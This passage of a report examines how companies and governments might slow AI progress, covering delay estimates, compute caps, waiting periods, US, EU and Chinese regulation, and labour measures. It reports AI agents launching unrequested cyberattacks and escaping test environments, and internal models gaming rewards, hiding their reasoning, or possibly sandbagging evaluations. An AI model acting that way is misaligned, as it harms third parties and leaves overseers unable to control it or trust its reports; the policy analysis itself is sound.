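times as fast. At a share of one half, that is 3 times. If labour and compute for experiments contribute equally to finding better algorithms, labour must rise by the square of this, or 9 times. Cotra allows for some uncertainty about the speed-up and gets 4 to 9 times, then raises the estimate to about 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from their internal models.

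But if algorithms supply 80% of progress, as Kaplan's account might suggest, they need to improve only 2.25 times as fast, and labour has to rise about 5 times instead of 9. METR's lower estimate makes a bigger difference. If Anthropic's overall pace has risen 1.4 times rather than doubled, the same calculation with algorithms supplying half of progress gives a labour gain of only about 3 times. That is much closer to what OpenAI's figures imply, and it would mean that the staff who report a gain of 12 times greatly overestimate how much the models help.

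Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. That requires each gain in research speed to bring the next one sooner, even though the supply of chips grows much more slowly than the number of copies can. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, as Mowshowitz points out, so outsiders can't check how METR dealt with the shortage of compute for experiments.

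## How much can AI companies slow this by delaying models?

A short delay to a new model barely slows AI research, because the company's researchers keep using the models they already have. In November 2026 Anthropic put off training its next large model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Keeping a finished model from customers can protect jobs for longer, but only until a competitor sells something as good. Meanwhile, older models stay on sale, and companies keep adding chips to run them.

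### Four things a company can delay

A company can delay training a model, releasing it, opening it up to all customers, or using it for its own research.

| What the company delays | What slows down | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Everything that needs the new model | Work and research with older models |
| Release | Customers' use of the new model, and rivals' attempts to imitate it | The company's own research with it |
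| Wider access, through quotas or a list of approved users | Growth in the number of copies at work | Work by everyone who has access |
| Use in the company's research | Development of later models | Customers' use, if the model is on sale |

Suppose a new model can negotiate disputed insurance claims, which earlier models did badly. If its developer keeps it in-house, insurance advisers keep that work, but the developer can still run thousands of copies to write code and check experiments. Few people do frontier AI research, so an internal model can change how most of them work while hardly anyone else notices. The advisers are affected later, when the company releases a successor that the internal model helped to build.

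Unreleased models can also affect other fields through the results their owners publish. Mills (2026) reports in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to present the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

The effect of a delay also depends on what it blocks. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes a delay that stops a company from using a new version internally but lets it keep training that version. If training were blocked too, better methods would accumulate unused, and the next model could then improve in one large jump. Developers would also have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

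### From the July letter to OpenAI's second pause

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). More than 1,000 had signed it by early August, and the count later reached 1,386. The signatories wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that competition pressures each company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down deliberately, but didn't ask anyone to stop immediately. Ilya Sutskever added that people should build those tools before they need them.

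Amodei went further in September and called on developers to slow down. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The other was an incident during the summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including one on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company with roughly an employee's access, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with other governments. Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators straight away. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

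On 25 September OpenAI announced a pause of its own, after another of its agents got out of a test environment. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Beijing newspaper's account of the company's statement, the pause covered training, evaluation and tool use for the newest generation of models. ChatGPT and the service for software developers kept running. OpenAI said it would abandon the affected training run and start a new one with more work on alignment (making the model do what its developers intend). It said it might pause again.

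This was OpenAI's second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The company had improved its test security after the Hugging Face attack, but Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the improvements were insufficient. The pause also covered tool use, so the newest models could not work as agents in OpenAI's own research. While it lasted, it therefore slowed AI development more than a delay to training alone would have.

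### Fears inside the companies

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

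The sources described two technical problems. Training rewards a model for high scores, and more capable models get better at earning them by cheating. Researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hid or misrepresented their reasoning.

OpenAI said in response that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt it. We can't tell from anonymous accounts how many employees share these fears, although over a thousand signed a milder version in July. Anthropic's point about internal models is hard to dispute, since unreleased models were behind the Hugging Face attack.

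### Anthropic's November measures

Six days after the Axios report, Amodei announced several measures that Anthropic was taking on its own. The company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

The company will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei proposed a longer wait for the whole industry, perhaps 60 to 90 days to begin with.

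Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees off teams that make models more capable and onto work such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Customers can still use all of its current models.

Some readers doubted that the training delay slowed Anthropic much. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining one set of models and would be using its chips for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that staff would probably expose a fake pause. Moving 100 specialists, however, is harder to explain as part of the normal training cycle.

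### Why six weeks becomes two or three days

The AI Futures Project published its estimate the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland gives a median of two to three days for the effect of the training delay and says the true figure is probably a little higher. In the project's model of the research loop, the delay postpones one large training run, but Anthropic's staff and agents keep looking for better methods, which the run can use when it starts in January.

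A simplified calculation with invented numbers gives a similar result. Suppose the new model would make research 5% faster than the current one. In 42 days, Anthropic would do 44.1 days' worth of research with the new model, measured at the current pace, and 42 days' worth without it. A 42-day delay would therefore set research back by two days, the time the company would need to make up the difference once the model arrives. If the new model made research 50% faster, the same delay would set research back by 14 days.

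The answer therefore depends on how much the next model would add to research and on whether improvements to existing models can produce a dangerous capability. If only the postponed model could have that capability, it might arrive almost six weeks late.

A waiting period has more effect because it applies to every new model. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's model to calculate the effect on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

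| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each model | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each model | 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later (60-day wait) |

Each late model slows work on the next, which then has to wait too, so later milestones slip by more than one wait. But research continues during each wait because the company can use its previous model, which is only slightly worse. The mathematician Olle Häggström dismisses a 14-day wait as hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, but the total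 delay would be that long only if research stopped completely during each one.

All of these figures come from one group's model, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. The model also assumes very fast progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the forecasters all expected full automation of AI research in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. If progress is slower than that, each new AI model will probably add less to research, and waiting for it will set research back even less.

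### Cutting the compute for research

A company could slow its research much more by giving it fewer chips. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that limiting research on more capable AI to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They call this a rough estimate.

The example company starts with 64% of its compute in this research and 19% in serving customers. After the change, research gets 19% and customers get 51%, with most of the rest going to safety work and filters against misuse. The company could then run about 2.7 times as many copies for customers on the same chips. This would slow the arrival of better models but speed up the spread of existing ones. The change would help people who fear losing control of AI, but a translator whose work current models can already do would face more competition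 sooner.

Waiting periods and compute limits can also work together. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates compute limits about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. Limits slow research immediately, whereas waiting periods matter most later, when each model is much better than the last.

### What a late release leaves unchanged

Suppose a company finishes a model when its chips could run a million copies of it. If its capacity grows 4.6-fold a year, as the world's did in the year to mid-2026, and each copy keeps needing the same share of a chip, the number of copies it could run at release depends on the delay:

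| Release delayed by | Copies on release day |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 million |
| Six weeks | 1.2 million |
| One year | 4.6 million |

The company could have 4.6 million copies after a year whether it released the model immediately or held it back until then. A late release gives workers a year without competition from the new model, but it doesn't reduce the number of copies they face afterwards. Employers would get the whole supply at once, probably at a lower price, whereas an early release would start them with a million expensive copies and add more as chips arrived. They would still need time to reorganise around the model, so jobs wouldn't disappear immediately.

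The growth rate may well be lower, since Epoch AI expects it to slow. If it were 2.5-fold a year, a model released a year late would start with 2.5 million copies. During the delay, the company can use the extra chips to run more copies of its older models, which can already do some of the work.

### Rivals, open-weight models and distillation

A company that delays a model on its own protects jobs only until someone else offers an equivalent. According to the essay that announced Anthropic's measures, US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic withheld a model for a year and a US rival released an equivalent after three months, employers would wait only three months. If every US company held back, employers might wait until a Chinese company published an open-weight model of the same quality, which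 nobody could recall once its files were public.

Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay in this race because it uses up between an eighth and a quarter of a 6- to 12-month lead.

A delay by the leading companies can slow their followers too. In distillation, a company trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, which it can't do if nobody outside the company that built the stronger model has access to it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slower US progress would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distil and less to steal.

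Withholding a release prevents distillation by outsiders but not theft. Someone who steals the weights of an internal model gets the whole model at once, including everything its owner learned while holding it back. This is a good reason to use a delay to improve security, as Anthropic says it is doing.

The United States may have more room to slow down than its lead of a few months suggests. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026, Forethought) argues that the country's main advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China. Parrack estimates that a leading US company with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one could do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, so it could slow down to improve safety and still keep pace later. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies.

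Parrack adds that a careful pace may lose little time overall, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. But the argument depends on US export controls still limiting China's supply of chips. China could also pool its compute in one project while American companies kept theirs separate.

### Is the extra time worth having?

Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly. Amodei believes that if companies took an extra year or two to work on alignment before models reach critical capabilities, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He also wants time for public debate.

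By the AI Futures Project's estimates, neither Anthropic's 14-day wait nor the proposed 60 to 90 days would gain that much time. Lifland also doubts that a year or two would be enough and wants a delay of many years. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reports that in July the project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040.

Workers would gain from a delay mainly through ordinary turnover. If a tenth of an employer's staff leave each year, a one-year delay would let it cut its workforce by a tenth without dismissing anyone, while a six-week delay would allow a cut of about 1%. Students would also have time to choose a different course, and governments could prepare support before many people needed it. These benefits aren't guaranteed, and an employer that expects a better model next year may stop hiring now.

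Using more chips for safety research might achieve most of what a delay would. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a company that can take these chips either from customers or from research on more capable AI. Taking them from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. If the company does much of the safety work early, this cuts the modeled probability of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower. The best rule Gan tested that also slowed capability research reduced the probability by less than one additional percentage point.

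The probabilities and the rate at which safety research reduces risk are both assumptions. If some problems become visible only in more capable models, early safety work might miss them. Gan's approach and Larsen and Dean's also have opposite effects on jobs, because Gan's leaves fewer chips for customers' copies.

Delay also has drawbacks. Patients wait longer for treatments that better models might have helped find, and customers can't use tools that already exist. If companies keep their best models for themselves, they could gain a large advantage over everyone else in science and business, and outsiders would know less about what the models can do. Mills describes a compromise in which outsiders could use frontier models only through products built for particular fields, such as mathematics.

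A careful company also has to consider who would lead if it stopped. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post gives an example in which the future has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops advanced AI quickly and a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would make a good future less likely. However, every company can believe it is the careful one. In the same example, a joint slowdown would be better than either option if it raised the chance above 80%.

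Karpf objects to letting the companies decide. When Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI commercially and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that froze every company's position would benefit the leader. That gives outsiders a reason to check what Anthropic does, although Anthropic risks losing its lead if it delays its own models while rivals remain free to continue.

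### What a joint delay would need

If all the leading companies slowed down together, none would fall behind the others. But each would need to know that the others were complying, and a company can train or run a model without anyone outside noticing.

Larsen and Dean propose that companies record every job on their chips, including who ran it, on which model and for how many hours. The companies would sort the jobs into those that make AI more capable and those that don't, and publish the totals once an independent auditor has checked them. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that even a rule about internal use needs such records. Otherwise a company could obey the rule on the chips that auditors see and break it on others.

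annawang proposes a waiting period that starts when an auditor receives a hash from the developer. The hash is a short code calculated from the model's weights. Any change to the weights changes the code, so the developer can't swap in a different model later. The auditor could permit early use of one model in an emergency, for instance to counter another model already causing damage.

Classifying jobs as safety or capability research is harder than counting them. A study of why agents cheat, for example, may help a company make them safer but also help them complete more tasks. Larsen and Dean would count such work as capability research, which would prevent companies from relabelling ordinary projects as safety work but would also discourage some useful safety research. Outside evaluators could help with unclear cases, and Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators.

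Companies also can't arrange all of this alone. Rivals that agree to hold back products may break competition law, and Amodei says some of the most useful forms of coordination would need government support. An agreement among American companies would leave out Chinese developers. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead, so China would probably have to join. Chinese and American companies would then each need to open their records to auditors the other side trusted.

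## How much can governments slow it by regulation?

Governments could slow the scenario most by limiting the compute that companies use for AI research, or by requiring human approval for work that copies could otherwise do alone. Few of the rules in force in December 2026 did either. Most made AI companies publish safety plans and report accidents, or gave officials access to new models for a few weeks before release. These requirements do not reduce the number of copies that existing chips can run.

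The effect of a rule depends on where it acts.

| Where the rule acts | Number of copies | What copies can do | What people may use them for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's release | Same, because the chips run older models | Customers get new abilities later | Same |
| Research on new models | Same or higher, if chips move from research to customers | New abilities arrive later for everyone | Same |
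| Chips and electricity | Lower, or the same number in other places | New abilities arrive somewhat later | Same |
| The work itself | Same, unless customers want fewer | Same | Narrower |

### A voluntary review and a forced withdrawal

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the National Security Agency decides which models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

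The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. Just Security argued that the president couldn't lawfully have imposed licensing without relying on an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress.

As written, the order slows very little. The developer can use the model for its own research during the 30 days, and customers keep the previous model. The order would not cover a model that could replace every bookkeeper but was poor at hacking.

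Ten days later the Commerce Department used an older power, export controls, which let it restrict technology that goes abroad or to foreigners. Brennan Center (2026) describes a federal ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. Lee (2026) reported in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the government forced Anthropic to pull its two most powerful models from the market on 12 June. Few AI companies know their users' nationalities, which may be why Americans lost access too. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July, according to the October analysis in *Lawfare*.

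The withdrawal left customers without the best models for 19 days. It probably changed the number of copies running very little, since Anthropic could run its older models on the same chips.

OpenAI was next, confirming on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. OpenAI said it didn't think this should become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration reportedly finished its framework for such reviews in early August but did not publish it, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls it voluntary in name only.

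A government can stop the sale of a model within days if a law already gives it the power. But nobody outside the administration knew what standard a model had to meet to avoid being withdrawn. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a series of interventions without clear rules, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* points out that the administration had been feuding with Anthropic for almost a year over military uses of Claude. Such a power may slow companies that are out of favour more than it slows AI as a whole. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, also warns that officials who can block a company's revenue can demand other things in return, including limits on speech.

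### Europe and China

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). The Commission had negotiated access to Anthropic's Mythos model before then, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

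A company with $50 billion a year in revenue would risk a fine of up to $1.5 billion, which it might treat as a cost of business. Losing its European customers would hurt more. But as long as chips are scarce, the company could sell other customers the copies that Europeans can't use. European rules would slow AI elsewhere only if companies changed or delayed a model worldwide to satisfy them.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission can control what companies sell in Europe but has much less power over the internal work that produces the next model.

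Since August 2023, China has regulated companies that offer generative AI to the public. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The James Madison Institute calls this a government veto over which AI products people can use and what content those products may produce. However, the rules exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a bank could run a million copies in its back office without this approval.

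China's government is encouraging AI adoption. In August 2025, its State Council set a target of more than 70% penetration for AI agents and smart devices by 2027. China's rules give the state strong control over public chatbots, but they do little to limit how many copies of an AI system run or how much office work those copies take over.

### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

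| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Status in early December | Revised bill | New bill, announced 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards |
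| Limits on growth in capabilities | No | No | Regulator could require them |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one with a Republican sponsor, Maloy, and the only one that addresses how fast AI improves. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, not just before release. The regulator could require a company to keep a set level of human oversight and to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing them. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

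A limit on capabilities would be hard to apply because the regulator would have to measure them. METR's time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. A rule that allowed one doubling every six months would cut that to fourfold. But a company could comply by improving its model only at skills the test doesn't measure, or by training the model to do badly on the test. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a blueprint for federal rules and found that the blueprint's most important requirements relied on evaluation methods that did not yet exist.

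Limits on inputs are easier to check because auditors can count chips and hours. If the regulator limited research on more capable AI to 15% of a company's compute, the delay could be about a year, which is what Larsen and Dean estimated for such a limit.

The bill's biggest weakness is how late most of it would take effect. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If that happened in March 2027, they would start in September 2028. That would be too late if companies fully automate AI research in 2027, as the AI Futures Project's forecasters expected.

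Passage is also far from certain. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that there was no consensus and that the president opposed regulation. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control Congress, but to enact a bill they would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

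A narrower bill might pass sooner. In July Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports. The bill followed the cyberattack by OpenAI's agents. This power could stop every copy of a dangerous model that runs on its maker's chips, but it would do nothing about a safe model that takes over bookkeeping.

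### Export controls move copies around

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Parrack estimates that America has about nine times as much AI compute as China, which gives a rough idea of how much capacity the controls affect. At that ratio, if America has 90 units of compute, China has 10. If China would have had 30 without the controls, they have kept 20 units out of the country, or at most a sixth of the 120 units the two would have had together.

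The controls reduce the number of copies in China, but they probably reduce the world total by much less than a sixth. Memory is in such short supply that buyers elsewhere have taken most of the chips that China couldn't buy. The controls would limit the total more if factories could make more chips than the permitted buyers wanted.

Chinese companies also find ways around the controls. In December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the alleged diversion of chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of it, according to Hashim and colleagues.

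### Forty votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* reports that opponents objected to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

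The capacity these votes could affect depends on what the industry would have built in those places. Dean forecast that AI data centres would draw about 60 gigawatts worldwide by the end of 2027. The table shows the loss if each of the 40 successful measures stops one site that would have opened by then and nobody builds a replacement. The last column shows how long the world would take to make up that loss if computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year.

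| Average size of a blocked site | Total blocked | Share of 60 gigawatts | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 megawatts | 2 gigawatts | 3% | 2 weeks |
| 250 megawatts | 10 gigawatts | 17% | 10 weeks |
| 950 megawatts | 38 gigawatts | 63% | A little over a year |

The figure in the last row is far too high, because 950 megawatts is about the size of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026. Many of these towns probably had no site due to open by the end of 2027, and the United States has more than 19,000 other municipalities where developers can look for land. A loss of 3% or less seems most likely.

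That could change if whole states followed. A video caption published with Baeza Garcia (2026), *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, refers to New York governor Kathy Hochul's one-year ban on AI construction. Developers can move to another state more easily than to another country, but they need large sites with power, which are already scarce. Unlike a delay to one model, a shortage of sites reduces the number of copies of every model.

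### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Governments have more direct control over the work itself, because many jobs already require a licence. They can reserve certain decisions for people, regardless of what the copies can do. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing therapy, though licensed therapists may still use it for administrative work. Since January 2025 California has required a licensed doctor or other qualified professional to make the decision when a health insurer refuses treatment as medically unnecessary.

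Utah, by contrast, is letting AI do more prescribing, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). The state already let one company's AI renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. On 5 October it began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions to patients who haven't seen a doctor, which the company says is a first in the United States. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

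A doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. From then until the 500th patient, the AI prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews each decision afterwards. After that, a doctor checks only a weekly sample.

These stages greatly affect how many patients the copies can treat. In the first stage, a doctor who needs three minutes for each review can approve 160 prescriptions in an eight-hour day, so the number of doctors limits the number of patients. In the last stage, reviewing a weekly sample of 50 would take two and a half hours whether the AI had treated 500 people that week or 50,000.

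The first 500 patients also provide less reassurance than one might expect. If the AI's choices seriously harmed one patient in a thousand, there would be a 61% chance that none of the 500 would be harmed. That may be acceptable for acne creams but not for blood thinners. Utah seems to have started in a sensible place, and a good record there will make it easier to argue for adding the next medicine.

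Even a permanent rule that a person must review everything protects few jobs if one reviewer can approve what ten people used to produce. If the law requires checks on only one piece in twenty, the same reviewer can cover the work of 200. Reviewers who almost never find a mistake also tend to stop looking carefully, so the review may become little more than a signature.

### Liability, layoffs and taxes

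Liability law raises the cost of using a copy if the owner has to pay for its mistakes. If the copy that costs $5 an hour makes a $100,000 mistake once every 10,000 hours, liability adds $10 an hour, for a total of $15. If the worker who costs $50 an hour makes one every 5,000 hours, liability adds $20, for a total of $70, so the copy is still far cheaper. But if the copy makes one every 1,000 hours, it costs $105 an hour and the worker keeps the job.

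Liability slows the use of AI most where AI is unreliable and mistakes are expensive, and this effect weakens as models improve, even if the law stays the same. The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Developers might respond by charging more or refusing dangerous work, including some whose risks their customers would have accepted.

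Lawmakers have so far mostly sought information about layoffs. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers who file a notice of mass layoffs whether AI or automation was a reason. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a federal bill that would make large companies report layoffs caused by AI to the Department of Labor. Neither measure would stop an employer from replacing workers with AI. Employers can also attribute layoffs to a reorganisation, and they don't have to file a notice if they just stop hiring, which is how most of the displacement seen by mid-2026 seems to have happened.

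China's existing labour law may protect current staff better. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities published in December 2025, arbitrators ruled that a company had unlawfully dismissed a map data collector after moving the work to AI. They reasoned that the company had chosen to adopt AI, so this was not the kind of unforeseeable change that justifies ending a contract. A rule like this slows displacement to the pace at which staff leave, but it does not help graduates whom the company would otherwise have hired.

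Some politicians want to tax automation directly. In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a "robot tax" on large companies that replace workers with machines. To keep the $50-an-hour worker cheaper than the $5-an-hour copy, a government would need a tax of more than $45 an hour, or 900%. A 50% tax would bring in revenue but would raise the copy's price only to $7.50 an hour.

Even a tax that doubled the price would cause little delay if costs fell at Epoch AI's rate of 13-fold a year, because the price would return to its pre-tax level in about three months. If costs only halved each year, that would take a full year. The tax office would also have to decide what counts as automation, which is difficult because spreadsheets replace clerks too, and a new firm that has never employed anyone hasn't replaced any workers.

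### If companies go elsewhere

RANE warns that US limits on releasing and exporting models could help Chinese rivals win, and Sutskever expected faster growth in countries with friendlier rules. This objection is serious for rules on how customers use AI. If Germany banned AI from drafting contracts, a German firm could buy its drafts from abroad or secretly run an open-weight model.

Companies would find it harder to escape rules about chips by moving abroad. Dean expected 50 of the 60 gigawatts to be in the United States, and a company can't move a data centre the way it can move its headquarters. A US limit on research compute would therefore cover most of the world's capacity from the first day. Building replacements abroad would take years and need chips that the US could refuse to sell. Licensing rules are also hard to avoid by moving, because a pharmacy in Utah has to follow Utah's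 law wherever the AI runs.

Lifland and colleagues suggest pacing AI by starting with American rules and then trying to extend them to other countries. That could work as long as the US lead lasts.

### Slow laws and fixed thresholds

Governments don't always need new legislation, which is slow to pass. The Commerce Department was able to act against Anthropic ten days after an order that gave it no new power to do so, because export-control law already did. Congress could likewise pass a general law once and let an agency update the details. The agency would still have to consult on its rules and defend them in court, which can take years. Using emergency powers avoids that delay but risks more decisions like the one in June.

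Another problem is that many rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, while better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. The July version of the FRONTIER Act counted a company as a "frontier developer" if it had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Kaplan wrote in December that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less. A company that never exceeded the threshold would be exempt however capable its models became.

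Lawmakers can use several tests at once. The July bill placed stricter duties on developers with high revenue and spending, and its top tier covered about five companies. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The US executive order uses measured hacking ability and has no compute threshold.

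A lower compute threshold also stays effective for longer. If the compute needed for the same result falls by two-thirds each year, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take fewer than 10^25 in about two years. A threshold based on a company's total spending is harder to avoid, because the leading companies spend far more on research than on any single training run. But it would miss a small company that copied the leaders' methods, so regulators would still need to test what models can do.

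How much regulation slows companies also depends on the penalties. The July bill set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A company with $50 billion in revenue that broke one rule for a whole year would owe at most $365 million, or 0.7% of its revenue, and might well pay that to stay ahead.

### What could bind by the end of 2027

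Several rules are already binding, but they mostly require documentation and reporting. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The White House's new AI task force, the SI Force, has also told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, but auditors don't slow AI development by themselves.

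The European Commission could restrict a model during 2027 if its investigations find against Anthropic or OpenAI. The Commerce Department could repeat June's withdrawal at any time. Of the three proposals in Congress, only the SAFE AI Act, with its emergency powers, seems likely to matter by then, and only if Congress passes it quickly.

The most direct attempt to slow AI research within a year is a California bill, SB 27, introduced in December by Senator Josh Becker. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill would cap the share of compute that the largest developers use for frontier research, including training, experiments and running agents, from 1 April 2027. It would also make them wait after each change to a model's weights before using that model to automate research, though they could still sell it to customers during the wait. The bill covers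 developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations.

The AI Futures Project's enthusiasm for the bill is unsurprising, since it advised one of the co-sponsors. But the bill does target the two things that the project's estimates suggest would slow research most. Like any cap on research compute, the bill could also free chips to run more copies of current models.

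Getting SB 27 into force by April would be difficult. California laws normally take effect the January after they pass, and an earlier start needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. The federal government might also challenge the law in court. The Justice Department has already intervened in a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination (Pillsbury, 2026). If a judge suspended SB 27 during such a case, its supporters could lose most of the year they hope to gain.
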